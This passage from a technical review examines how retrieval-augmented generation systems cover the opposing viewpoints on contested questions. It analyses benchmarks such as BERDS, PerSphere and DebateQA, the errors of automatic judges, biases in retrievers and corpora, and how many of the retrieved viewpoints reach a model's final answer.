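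More direct evidence also suggests that rankings are lopsided. When the top five passages in BERDS contained just one side, it was more often the side that agreed with the question. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared an embedding ranking with random picks from the same pool of relevant items, with up to 1,024 tokens per selection. On 34 questions from the European Social Survey, the random picks contained 84% of the viewpoints on average, and the top-ranked items contained 73%. On six questions from the World Values Survey, the figures were 91% and 78%. The ranking therefore favored some viewpoints beyond their share of the pool. But both methods scored 91% on 97 questions from debating sites, so rankings do not always have this effect. Random picks would also be useless on the open web, where almost everything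 is irrelevant.

One survey question asked how people differ in their views of institutional corruption. Of the 508 items in its pool, 223 supported the view that corruption is pervasive and 16 supported the view that institutions are free of it. Random picking would take about 30 items on average to find one of those 16, but there was room for about five. On a question about voting, with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "not eligible", one method designed to avoid repetition picked 12 items that all gave the same answer.

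Embedding search may also miss viewpoints when the passages expressing them have embeddings that are far apart, because the question's single embedding can't be close to all of them. In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four retrievers on factual questions with several answers. The retrievers found every answer less often when the embeddings of the passages containing the answers were farther apart. The researchers also trained a retriever on artificial data in which each query had five widely separated targets. When it used a single embedding for the query, it found all five in its top ten results at most about 20% of the time.

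This explanation may fit some contested questions better than others. A passage on free tutoring and one on medical errors use different vocabulary, so their embeddings may well be far apart. But "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" and "ChatGPT will do more good than harm" use almost the same words. As Duan and colleagues point out, similar wording can express different viewpoints. When the two sides argue in the same terms, their embeddings may be so close that the retriever barely distinguishes them. In that case, the number of passages each side has in the corpus matters more.

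### How the judge's errors affect the figures

Chen and Choi tested the judge on 542 passage-viewpoint pairs they had labeled themselves, and its answers matched their labels on 87.6%. But the passage supported the viewpoint in only 16.8% of the pairs, so answering "no" every time would have matched 83.2%. The judge scored 62.2 out of 100 on F1, a more demanding measure that is high only if a judge finds most cases of support and most of the cases it reports are correct.

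People found the task difficult too. Two people labeled 176 of the pairs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One person's labels had an F1 of 65.8 when scored against the other's, hardly better than the judge's. Some of the judge's measured error is therefore disagreement about what it takes to support a viewpoint.

Chen and Choi do not report how many of the judge's errors were wrong "yes" answers and how many were wrong "no" answers, but both numbers can be calculated from their figures because the judge answered "yes" for 15.8% of the pairs.

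| Approximate number of pairs | People saw support | People saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answered "yes" | 55 | 31 |
| Judge answered "no" | 36 | 420 |

The judge missed 36 of 91 true cases (40%) and gave false credit in 31 of 451 others (7%). The chance of false credit grows with k, because a viewpoint counts as found if the judge marks any one of the k passages as supporting it. If errors were independent, a viewpoint that none of the passages supported would get false credit 30% of the time at k = 5, 51% at k = 10 and 99.9% at k = 100, which would make the score of 83.1% nearly worthless.

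The rate can't be that high throughout, because every retriever would then have scored almost 100% at k = 100, and DPR on Wikipedia scored 36.7%. Independent errors at a rate of about 0.9% per passage would be enough to produce that whole score through false credit alone. The 542 test pairs came from the top five results of two retrievers, where passages tend to be on topic and easy to mistake for support. Passages further down are more often irrelevant, which makes them easier to reject.

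However, an error rate of 0.9% could still inflate the figure at k = 100. If each question without full coverage lacked exactly one side, a true coverage of 57% would be enough to produce the measured 83.1%. Under the same assumption, the measured 45.7% at k = 10 would correspond to a true 40%, and the measured 30.6% at k = 5 to a true 27%. The real inflation may be smaller, because the 0.9% rate is based on the assumption that DPR never truly found both sides on Wikipedia, and because errors probably cluster on certain questions. It may also be larger, because Contriever returned many more passages that argued for one side, and a passage against a viewpoint is easier to mistake for support than one about something else.

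The judge sometimes misses passages that support a side, which lowers the scores, mostly when few passages are retrieved. If only one retrieved passage supports a side, the judge misses that side 40% of the time. If three do, it would miss all of them only about 6% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. At k = 5 and k = 10, these misses therefore partly offset the judge's false credit. At k = 100, false credit has the larger effect, so the 83.1% is probably too high and is less trustworthy than the figures for k = 5 and k = 10.

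### Measurements on other collections

Other researchers report the average share of viewpoints found at each depth, as in the Cover@k of Luo and colleagues, but not how often every viewpoint is found. Most recently, in *MULTI3IR*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) tested three recent embedding models on a collection of about a million texts and images. They used about 1,000 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, with roughly five viewpoints each. They also tested the models on the ArguAna questions from BERDS, but checked for particular documents already known to support each side, so they didn't need a judge.

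| Average share of viewpoints found | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, easier set, best retriever | – | 91% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, harder set, best retriever | – | 69% | 77% | 86% |
| Song and colleagues, Stack Exchange, three retrievers | 16–21% | 22–29% | 28–36% | 42–52% |
| Song and colleagues, ArguAna questions, three retrievers | 54–79% | 65–89% | 74–95% | 92–99% |

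Luo and colleagues' harder set has about five viewpoints per question. If each viewpoint had the same independent chance of appearing, average coverage of 69%, 77% and 86% would mean full coverage on only about 15%, 26% and 45% of questions. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because some questions are easier than others and their viewpoints tend to appear together. The two corpora were small, with 4,107 and 8,092 documents, and a web corpus has far more passages that can take up places in the top k.

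The conversion is more certain for ArguAna because every question has two viewpoints. An average share of 79% at k = 5 means that at least 58% of questions had both viewpoints covered, since the other 42% could have had at most one. NV-Embed-v2 achieved 44% on ArguAna questions in BERDS at the same depth. The difference may not be due to better retrievers, because Song and colleagues looked for documents they knew were in the collection, while Chen and Choi searched the web at large and relied on the judge.

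The Stack Exchange results are much lower, partly because the viewpoints are of a different kind. For the question "Why are so few foods blue?", one viewpoint covers why blue pigments are rare in nature and another covers how people perceive blue food. These are parts of a full answer rather than competing positions on a contested question, and the documents often come from different fields. The scoring was also strict because it counted only documents on a prepared list. When a language model judged each retrieved document instead, the share found at k = 20 rose from 28–36% to 45–50%.

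Song and colleagues conclude that "the failure is not one of retrieval depth but of query understanding". They base this on a second experiment, in which they searched with a description of each viewpoint instead of the question. These searches found 34–45% of the viewpoints with 5 documents and 72–78% with 100. Their advantage over searching with the question was at least as large with 100 documents as with 5, so retrieving more documents did not make up for a poor query. But the conclusion goes too far if it means that depth is unimportant, because going from 5 to 100 documents raised the share found by 26 to 31 points with the original question and by 31 to 38 points with the descriptions.

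Retrieving more passages helped least when the viewpoints were scattered. With one of the models, Song and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by how far apart the supporting documents' embeddings were. When it retrieved 100 passages, the retriever found 70% of the viewpoints in the most tightly clustered group and 29% in the most scattered one.

These depths are measured in items of different lengths. OpenAI's default limit of 20 pieces of text, at 800 tokens each, allows about as many words as 120 BERDS passages. The 20 pieces would probably cover fewer viewpoints, because consecutive paragraphs of one document usually support the same view.

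Duan and colleagues fixed the number of tokens to control for unequal lengths. They also calculated the best score any selection from the pool could achieve, which shows whether a low score is due to the token limit or to a poor choice of items. The scores below give a viewpoint full credit if at least two sources support it and half credit if only one does.

| Average credit per viewpoint | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
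|---|---|---|---|
| European Social Survey, embedding ranking | 45% | 62% | 83% |
| European Social Survey, best possible selection | 66% | 93% | 100% |
| Debating sites, embedding ranking | 54% | 80% | 94% |
| Debating sites, best possible selection | 63% | 89% | 99% |

At 512 tokens, no selection could have provided two sources for every viewpoint. On the survey questions, 1,024 tokens were nearly enough, but the embedding ranking was 31 points below the best possible score. It needed more than 1,024 tokens to match what the best selection achieved with 512. On the debating questions, the ranking came much closer to the best selection at every budget, so most of its shortfall at 512 tokens was due to the token limit.

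## How the corpus, the retriever and the wording of the question change coverage

Chen and Choi used the same BERDS questions to search three corpora with up to five retrievers. The table gives MRecall@5, the share of questions for which the top five passages cover every viewpoint.

| Retriever | Wikipedia | Sphere (web snapshot) | Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 8.2% | 24.7% | 21.6% |
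| DPR | 6.2% | 3.9% | not reported |
| Contriever | 14.4% | 30.6% | 26.4% |
| TART | 15.4% | 36.0% | 27.6% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 17.9% | 39.5% | 35.4% |

### Wikipedia, a web snapshot and search results

Wikipedia has 22 million passages and Sphere has 906 million. The Google corpora, each built from the first 100 results for one question, average about 4,460 passages from 74 pages.

Every retriever except DPR covered more than twice as many questions on Sphere as on Wikipedia. The corpus could matter more than the retriever. BM25, which only matches words, covered 24.7% of questions on Sphere, while NV-Embed-v2, the strongest retriever in the table, covered 17.9% on Wikipedia.

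Wikipedia was weakest on survey questions. NV-Embed-v2 covered 8% of them with Wikipedia and 34% with Sphere, a web snapshot. On questions from debating arguments, it covered 23% with Wikipedia and 44% with Sphere. Wikipedia's editors aim for a neutral tone and have little reason to argue about whether a gun at home makes people feel safer, but people argue about it on the blogs and forums that a web snapshot includes.

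The Google corpora reached 90% of Sphere's score with NV-Embed-v2, although each was about 200,000 times smaller. Chen and Choi suggest that the difference in size explains the remaining gap. Google's ranking may also have contributed, because a retriever can't recover a side that is missing from the first 100 results. A coverage score from live search also may not stay accurate for long. Chen and Choi cite an earlier study that repeated its searches after two months and found that only 30% of the web addresses overlapped.

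### Differences between retrievers

The embedding retriever NV-Embed-v2 has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Contriever, another embedding retriever, has 110 million. On Sphere, NV-Embed-v2 covered 9 percentage points more of the questions. TART takes an instruction along with the question, and Chen and Choi attribute its advantage over Contriever to the instruction. But the version they used also reorders Contriever's top 100 results, so either the instruction or the reordering could explain the gain. The gain was 5 points on Sphere and only 1 point on the other two corpora.

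DPR was the only retriever to do worse on the larger corpus. The share of its top five passages that supported any listed viewpoint fell from 17% on Wikipedia to 11% on Sphere, while BM25's rose from 19% to 46%. DPR's developers trained it on factual questions paired with Wikipedia passages, and Chen and Choi suspect that what it learned does not carry over to other kinds of text. That training data contains nothing like a forum post, so DPR's embedding of one may not accurately represent what it says. With 906 million candidate passages, even a small proportion of misplaced embeddings can fill the top five. BM25 avoids this problem because it isn't trained on examples.

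*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) provides indirect support. Researchers built an irrelevant regularity into a dataset of 1,000 pairs of questions and relevant documents, then trained retrievers on it. The retrievers learned to place relevant documents in a separate region of the embedding space, whatever the question. The stronger the regularity, the more it affected a document's chance of being retrieved. The experiment did not involve DPR, but it shows how a retriever can learn what relevant documents usually look like instead of what makes them relevant.

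In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called PIR from six existing datasets. DPR beat BM25 on only one of the six, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where DPR found the right document in its top five 56% of the time and BM25 24%. On news articles sorted by political leaning, DPR did so 8% of the time and BM25 18%.

### Relevance and balance

A retriever can improve its coverage by finding more relevant passages or a more even mix of them. A simple calculation from the BERDS scores suggests that the number of relevant passages accounts for most of the differences in the table. On Sphere, 67% of NV-Embed-v2's top five passages supported a listed viewpoint. If the relevant passages were drawn at random from two equally common sides, they would cover both sides on 75% of questions, but the actual score was 39.5%, about half of that. On Wikipedia,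 where only 36% of the passages were relevant, random draws would cover both sides on 37% of questions, and the actual score was 17.9%, again about half.

The same ratio is between 0.47 and 0.62 for 13 of the 14 combinations of retriever and corpus. The exception is DPR on Sphere, at 0.75, but it found so few relevant passages that its ratio is less informative. Better retrievers and larger corpora supplied more relevant passages, but the mix of viewpoints remained about as uneven. These ratios are averages over very different questions, so the pattern is only approximate.

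Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, measured balance directly and also found small differences between retrievers. Their metric, DUO, places each document on a line between two opposing positions and calculates how spread out the first two documents are, then the first three, and so on. If three documents for capitalism come before three for socialism, the spread stays at zero until the fourth document is included. DUO gives more weight to the top of the list and rescales the result so that the best possible order of the same documents scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

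The researchers collected the pages in Google's top ten results for 452 questions on controversial topics. Seven openly available retrievers scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on these pages, and Google's own ranking scored 0.63, with lower scores meaning more balanced results. The most balanced of the seven retrievers was also one of the worst at finding relevant pages.

DUO measures order rather than coverage. The researchers also tested the retrievers on artificial articles, with four for each side of a question, so any five of the eight cover both sides, even in a ranking that DUO scores as heavily biased. Order still affects coverage in RAG when the cut-off falls before the second side appears. It may also matter to people who read the results themselves. In an experiment with real web pages, Ziems and colleagues found that a biased order shifted the opinions of the 99 participants who opened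 at least one link. The effect was not significant among all 225 participants, and those who chose to open a link may differ from the others.

### What the corpus lacks and what the retriever misses

Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from every retriever except NV-Embed-v2 to find out whether missing viewpoints were absent from the corpus or ranked too low by the retriever. The pool contained every viewpoint for 62.7% of questions on Wikipedia, 89.2% on Sphere and 81.0% on the Google results. Subtracting NV-Embed-v2's scores from these figures divides the questions roughly as follows.

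| Share of questions | Wikipedia | Sphere | Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every viewpoint in the top five | 17.9% | 39.5% | 35.4% |
| Every viewpoint in the pool, but not in the top five | 44.8% | 49.7% | 45.6% |
| At least one viewpoint missing from the pool | 37.3% | 10.8% | 19.0% |

About four in five failures on Sphere, and just over half on Wikipedia, were on questions for which the pool contained every viewpoint. Even on survey questions, where NV-Embed-v2 covered every viewpoint only 8% of the time, the pool of Wikipedia passages did so 55% of the time.

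The pool doesn't show what the whole corpus contains. It has at most 300 passages per question, because TART only reorders Contriever's results. A viewpoint missing from those passages may still be among the other 906 million. All the retrievers searched with the same question, so they may also have missed the same passages. The Google corpora include only Google's first 100 results, so a viewpoint that Google ranked lower counts as missing from the corpus.

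False credit from the automatic judge has the opposite effect. If the judge wrongly accepted only 0.3% of passages, and its errors were independent, it would credit 59% of the viewpoints missing from a pool of 300 passages. The 89.2% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what Sphere contains. The conclusion that ranking causes most failures on Sphere is more secure than the exact figure. Ranking would account for fewer than half of the failures only if the pool were missing a viewpoint on more than 30% of questions, rather than the measured 11%.

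A practical system may not be able to choose the right passages from the pool, because a retriever has to select them using only the question, while someone who already knows the viewpoints can pick one passage for each.

### The side that affirms the question

One-sided results more often supported the answer "yes" with every retriever that Chen and Choi examined. For example, one-sided results on whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good would more likely argue that it will do more harm.

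In PIR's collection of short arguments, Zhao and colleagues included as many supporting arguments as opposing ones. When they searched it with the bare claim, without asking for a side, an average of 58.5% of the relevant results were supporting arguments, ranging from 55.5% for DPR to 66.1% for Contriever. This imbalance can't be explained by a larger supply of supporting arguments, as it could be on the open web, where people may write more in favor of a claim than against it.

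Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a more recent and much larger model, has a similar leaning towards supporting arguments. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tested it on arguments for and against claims. Without extra training, it scored 0.617 for supporting arguments and 0.457 for attacking ones on NDCG@10, a measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant items are at the top of the first ten. Attacking arguments probably score lower because opponents often bring up something else, while supporters tend to repeat the claim's wording. For example, someone who disputes the claim that ChatGPT is harmful might argue that it will help poor pupils catch up, and never mention harm.

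This leaning toward the affirming side explains little of the low coverage in BERDS. If passages were drawn at random with Contriever's precision on Sphere, and the two sides were equally common, the draws would cover both sides on 62% of questions. The actual figure is 31%. Coverage would fall only to 60% if 58.5% of the relevant passages were on the affirming side, and to 56% if the share were 66.1%, as it is for Contriever.

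### Queries that take a side

The wording of a query also affects which side the retriever finds. Chen and Choi replaced each question with one of its two viewpoints, so that one search used "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" and another used "ChatGPT will do more good than harm". They measured the leaning of the results as

Δ = (p − n) / p

where p is the percentage of passages that support the affirming side and n is the percentage that support the other. On Wikipedia, searching with the affirming statement raised Δ for every retriever, and searching with the opposing statement lowered it. The other corpora gave the same pattern, except with DPR on the web.

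The direction of these shifts is clearer than their size, because Δ is not symmetric between the two sides. Δ is 0.33 when 30% of passages affirm and 20% oppose, but −0.5 when the percentages are swapped, even though the gap is 10 percentage points in both cases.

When a user types a firmly held opinion into a RAG system, the retriever may return passages that agree with it, before the language model generates any text. Chen and Choi call this effect retriever sycophancy, after the tendency of language models to agree with users. The cause is probably simpler in a retriever, which selects text that resembles the query.

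Most people reveal their views less openly than that. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, studied subtler signals with a collection of about 17,000 news articles that included equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning ones. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning query about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, the left-leaning query asked whether a higher minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asked whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

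The researchers calculated the lean of each set of results as the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by k, the number of articles retrieved. BM25 and all five embedding retrievers returned results that leaned further right for the right-leaning queries. The effect was small but appeared at every k from 5 to 100. At k = 10, the average difference within a pair of queries ranged from 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the difference amounts to one such replacement in every four to nine searches. On real questions from two political forums on Reddit, the embedding retrievers' differences were between 0.024 and 0.062, though liberals and conservatives there also asked about different topics.

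Tang and colleagues argue that the retrievers respond to more than vocabulary. They scored each query by how typical its words were of one political side, then statistically controlled for that score. Most of the difference remained for the paired queries. But the BM25 result casts doubt on this argument, because BM25 can respond only to words and its difference still barely changed, from 0.043 to 0.038. The score must therefore miss some of the influence of vocabulary, which could also explain part of the difference that remains for the embedding retrievers.

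Asking for the other side does not reliably correct a tilt caused by the wording of a query. PIR tests this with queries such as "find a claim that opposes the argument", followed by the argument. On most of the datasets, retrievers were on average less likely to return a correct document in the top five when the query asked for a particular perspective, and sometimes only half as likely. The best retriever, a sentence-embedding model called SimCSE, found the requested kind of document 44% of the time on average. A word such as "opposes" apparently makes little difference to the embedding of a long query.

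Searching with the opposing claim itself seems to work better than naming the stance. This fits the results of Chen and Choi and those of Song and colleagues, who found many more viewpoints when they searched with a description of each one. But this method requires the user, or another program, to know the missing viewpoint in advance.

Some of PIR's queries may also be impossible to satisfy from an article's text alone. When the query asked for news from left-wing, right-wing or center media, SimCSE found the correct article only 11% of the time, and articles do not usually state their publisher's politics.

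### Newer retrievers on PIR and BERDS

Song and colleagues also tested their three recent embedding models on PIR, searching with the original question alone. The table gives the average share of viewpoints the models found on PIR and on the ArguAna questions from BERDS.

| Retriever | PIR, k = 5 | PIR, k = 20 | PIR, k = 100 | ArguAna, k = 5 | ArguAna, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Embed | 51% | 69% | 87% | 79% | 99% |
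| GME-Qwen2-VL | 50% | 67% | 83% | 54% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 51% | 70% | 87% | 75% | 96% |

The three models were almost equal on PIR at k = 5 but 25 points apart on the debating arguments, so a ranking of retrievers from one benchmark may not hold on another. PIR's collections are also small, with 645 to 2,900 documents each. Even when the retrievers returned 100 documents, which is at least 3% of any collection, they missed 13–17% of the viewpoints.

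The averages don't show much about how many questions had every viewpoint covered. If every PIR question had two viewpoints, an average of 51% could mean that anywhere from 2% to 51% of the questions were fully covered.

Neither set of scores shows how much retrievers have improved, because Song and colleagues scored the ArguAna questions differently from Chen and Choi, and the PIR queries of Zhao and colleagues specified which perspective to retrieve.

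Song and colleagues also report that current retrievers have a "single-perspective bias" on their benchmark, where questions have about five viewpoints. For each question, they listed the viewpoints found in the top 20 documents ahead of those that were missing, and found that success was concentrated on the first in the list. But sorting produces this pattern even without bias. If a retriever had an independent 30% chance of finding each of five viewpoints, the first in the sorted list would be present for 83% of questions, the second for 47% and the third for 16%. The low coverage is real, but this analysis alone doesn't show that one viewpoint displaces the others.

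### Languages and countries

The language of a question largely determines which part of a multilingual corpus the retriever uses. In *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025), researchers searched Wikipedia in several languages at once. For English questions, 98.9% of the retrieved documents were in English. For German questions, 86.3% were in German, 10.2% in English and 3.1% in other languages. If the retriever returned 20 documents for a German question, about 17 would be in German, two in English and usually one or none in any other language. A viewpoint that people defend mainly in Polish or Turkish could easily be absent, even if the corpus contains plenty of text supporting it.

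Retrievers may also find some countries' documents more easily than others. Zhao and colleagues used SimCSE to search for news from particular countries in a collection with equal numbers of articles from each. Around 80% of searches for news from Brazil or Colombia returned the desired article in the top five results, compared with about 20% for France or Guatemala.

A few governments can supply a large share of a corpus. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, identified state media in large web collections that developers use to train language models and that retrieval systems can also search. State media supplied 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, but 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Outlets under government editorial control produced 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because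 editorially independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. A viewpoint can therefore become rarer in a corpus even if its supporters publish as much as before.

Li and colleagues then used these sources in a RAG system and asked four language models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. In one setting, the system searched only the state media of the country associated with the question's language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In the other, it searched the state media of all the claimants. With the combined corpus, every model gave more consistent answers across languages. Retrieving from one country's media shifted answers toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and written for foreign readers.

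With the combined corpus, the models also gave answers that agreed less often with Wikipedia. The researchers treat this as a loss of factual accuracy, which is debatable when the territory's ownership is in dispute. The models had to name a single country, so the experiment can't show whether they would have presented both claims if allowed to.

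## How many of the retrieved viewpoints reach the answer

A language model can receive documents from every side of a dispute and still write an answer that presents only one. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models on search results that human annotators had found to contain conflicting opinions. With a plain prompt, one of Google's models described the conflict neutrally on only 36% of the questions. When the model first had to identify the kind of conflict, the figure rose to 73%. The model therefore leaves out some viewpoints that it is able to find and state.

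Agrawal and colleagues argue that a system still fails its users if it retrieves diverse views but blends them into a false consensus. Few experiments count the viewpoints in a finished answer. Most measure something close to that, and some of the evidence on the effect of adding documents comes only from factual questions.

### Extracting viewpoints from one document at a time

In the PerSphere benchmark, Luo and colleagues count the reasons under two opposing claims as viewpoints. The benchmark has 1,064 contested questions, with an average of five to six viewpoints each. On compulsory vaccination, for example, the viewpoints include the state's duty to protect the community and a parent's right to decide. The easier set has 185 questions from a website of editorials, with one supporting document per viewpoint. The harder set has the remaining questions, which come from online debates and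 can have several supporting documents per viewpoint.

Luo and colleagues measured how many of the retrieved viewpoints a model could extract. They gave GPT-4-Turbo each relevant document with the claim it supported, and asked for a one-sentence summary of the support. GPT-4-Turbo then judged whether the summary entailed the listed viewpoint, meaning that anyone who accepts the summary must also accept the viewpoint. In the table below, GritLM is the best of the five retrievers they compared and BM25 is the weakest.

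| Average share of viewpoints | Easier set, k = 10 | Easier set, k = 20 | Harder set, k = 10 | Harder set, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the documents GritLM found | 90.5% | 96.8% | 68.7% | 77.0% |
| Extracted from those documents | 72.6% | 77.4% | 52.1% | 60.2% |
| In the documents BM25 found | 72.4% | 82.4% | 56.2% | 64.4% |
| Extracted from those documents | 58.1% | 65.4% | 41.8% | 48.7% |

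In every case, the model extracted between 74% and 80% of the viewpoints in the documents. This proportion hardly depended on the retriever or the number of documents, so better retrieval led to a nearly proportional gain in extracted viewpoints.

Flaws in the test may explain some of the missing 20–26%. Luo and colleagues also gave four models the correct documents directly. Three of them, each from a different company (LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet), extracted the right viewpoint from about 80% of the documents in the easier set and 60–61% in the harder one. Because such different models scored so similarly, the test may be limiting their scores. One of the listed viewpoints in favor of a soda tax is little more than the phrase "Investing in America", and a good summary of the supporting document could easily fail to entail it. A one-sentence summary of a document that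 makes two arguments also leaves one of them out. Two people who checked 100 of GPT-4's entailment judgments agreed with 83% and 86% of them.

But summarizing a single document for a known claim is also easier than writing a full answer, so the figures for a finished answer could be higher or lower than 77.4% and 60.2%.

The three larger models could usually tell the two sides apart, so this was not the main difficulty. Given a viewpoint and the two opposing claims, they chose the claim that the viewpoint supported with F1 scores between 89 and 95 out of 100. LLaMA-3.1-8B, the smallest model, scored 86 on the easier set but only 62 on the harder one.

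### Writing one answer from many documents

In the main experiment, each model received all the retrieved documents at once and had to write a structured summary with both claims, the reasons for each and references to the documents. GPT-4-Turbo compared the result with a reference summary and scored it from 1 to 10. The columns headed "perfect" are for prompts that contained all the relevant documents and no others. The other columns are for documents found by GritLM.

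| Model | Easier, k = 10 | Easier, k = 20 | Easier, perfect | Harder, k = 10 | Harder, k = 20 | Harder, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.81 | 6.41 | 8.08 | 4.95 | 4.90 | 6.10 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 7.68 | 7.54 | 8.58 | 5.23 | 5.11 | 6.63 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.99 | 8.16 | 8.75 | 6.20 | 6.04 | 7.33 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7.91 | 8.05 | 8.80 | 6.16 | 6.25 | 7.28 |

Going from 10 to 20 documents raised coverage by 8 percentage points in the harder set, but three models scored slightly lower and one slightly higher. In the easier set, the two stronger models scored slightly higher with the extra documents, and the two LLaMA models scored slightly lower.

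Perfect retrieval helped much more, and results on the easier set suggest that this was mostly because it removed irrelevant documents. The top 20 documents in that set already contained 96.8% of the viewpoints, so perfect retrieval could add very few. But around 14 of the 20 were irrelevant, since each question had about six viewpoints, with one document for each. Removing the irrelevant documents and adding the few missing ones raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score by 1.67 points and GPT-4-Turbo's by 0.59, so irrelevant text apparently distracted LLaMA, the weaker model, much more.

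These scores don't show how many viewpoints an answer contains. The scoring instructions also penalize overlapping viewpoints and irrelevant information, so a 6 instead of a 7 could mean that the answer omits a viewpoint, repeats one or includes something irrelevant. Two people who rated 50 of the summaries on similar criteria tended to give lower scores than GPT-4, and their scores had a correlation of 0.70 with GPT-4's.

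Luo and colleagues also tested two of the models with 100 documents, and reported scores of 4.43 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 6.06 for LLaMA-3.1-70B. The two figures look swapped. They probably refer to the harder set. If so, LLaMA scored almost a point higher than it did with 20 documents and Claude nearly two points lower, yet Luo and colleagues conclude from this experiment that smaller sets of documents tend to work better. If the figures are swapped, both models did worse with 100 documents, LLaMA by 0.68 points and Claude by 0.19. The appendix gives only retrieval results for 100 documents, so it doesn't settle the question. With so many documents, the models often added irrelevant material from memory and turned a single viewpoint into several.

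Scores also generally fell when Luo and colleagues reversed or shuffled the top 20 documents, which were originally ordered with the best matches first. They infer that models make most use of the beginning of the prompt. This could be a particular problem on contested questions if one side's passages fill the top of the ranking, because the model would make less use of the other side's. The experiment did not test this directly, since the scores are not broken down by side.

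Luo and colleagues raised scores by dividing the work. Four copies of a model each summarized part of the 20 documents, and a fifth merged the summaries and combined viewpoints with the same meaning. On the harder set, LLaMA-3.1-70B's score rose from 5.11 to 5.89, about halfway to its score with perfect retrieval. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet also improved. Shorter prompts are the obvious explanation, but the fifth copy was also instructed to refine the wording of each viewpoint, which may account for some of the gain. The method takes five model calls instead of one.

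### More documents at the same length

Adding documents normally makes the prompt longer, so either the length or the number of documents could cause the trouble. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *More Documents, Same Length*, using 2,417 factual questions that each require combining facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, to find the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics, a model first has to work out which state that was. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, most of which covered related topics but didn't help answer it.

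The researchers removed the useless paragraphs in stages, until only the two to four necessary ones were left. At each stage they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighboring text from the same Wikipedia articles, which kept the total length the same and the necessary facts in about the same position. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 models generally scored 5–10% better with fewer documents, while Qwen2 models did about equally well with any number.

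The kind of extra document mattered too. When Levy and colleagues filled the prompt with randomly chosen paragraphs instead of related ones, the larger models improved as the number of documents rose. They suggest that unhelpful documents confuse the model when they resemble the useful ones. Retrievers routinely return such documents because they select for similarity to the question.

It is unclear how far this applies to contested questions, because the extra documents in the experiment could never improve the answer, while the fifteenth document on a contested question may be the first to support the other side. Levy and colleagues also suggest that future models could benefit from discarding conflicting information. That makes sense when one of two conflicting dates must be wrong, but on a contested question it would remove viewpoints that a complete answer needs.

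A second factual experiment is weaker evidence because it used FLAN-T5 base, a small and old model. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) gave the model two to five passages for each of 500 questions. The retriever found the correct source for 73% of questions with two passages and 83% with five. The answers were best with three passages, when their average word overlap with the correct answer was 0.54, compared with 0.43 with five.

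However, the software cut off any prompt longer than 512 tokens. Prompts with five passages averaged 470 tokens, so some probably exceeded the limit. The question came after the passages, so the model may sometimes have answered without receiving it. Muthyam mentions truncation and an overload of context as possible causes of the decline.

### Retrieval compared with a better prompt

For contested questions, the wording of the prompt may matter more than retrieval. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested both with models from 2024. Its dataset has 2,941 questions with an average of 3.7 reference answers each. Each reference answer argues for one viewpoint in up to about 300 words. GPT-4 wrote these answers from three to five web pages per question, and human annotators removed the poor ones.

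To score a model's answer, Xu and colleagues show it to a much smaller language model with the instruction to restate it. They then calculate how well the small model would have predicted each reference answer. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The perplexity is 4 if the small model gives every token of a reference answer a probability of one in four, and 1 if it predicts every token with certainty. An answer that contains much of the reference answers' content makes them easier to predict, so lower scores are better.

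Xu and colleagues define the final score as the sum of the perplexities for all of a question's reference answers, but the published scores must be averages. A perplexity can't be below 1, so the sum for a typical question would be at least 3.7, but some published scores are close to 2.

The next table combines two of their experiments. For the first three columns of scores, five models answered 100 questions without being told to cover different viewpoints. In plain retrieval, the model received ten pieces of text from Google's search results, each about 2,000 characters long. Together they were about as long as 33 BERDS passages. In the agent version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran up to three searches, choosing the later ones based on what it had found, and passed on at most nine pieces. For the last two columns, the models answered 200 questions without retrieval.

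| Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Agent retrieval | Basic prompt | Prompt asking for a comprehensive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.02 | 3.94 | 3.70 | 3.91 | 2.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.63 | 4.12 | 3.65 | 4.63 | 3.14 |
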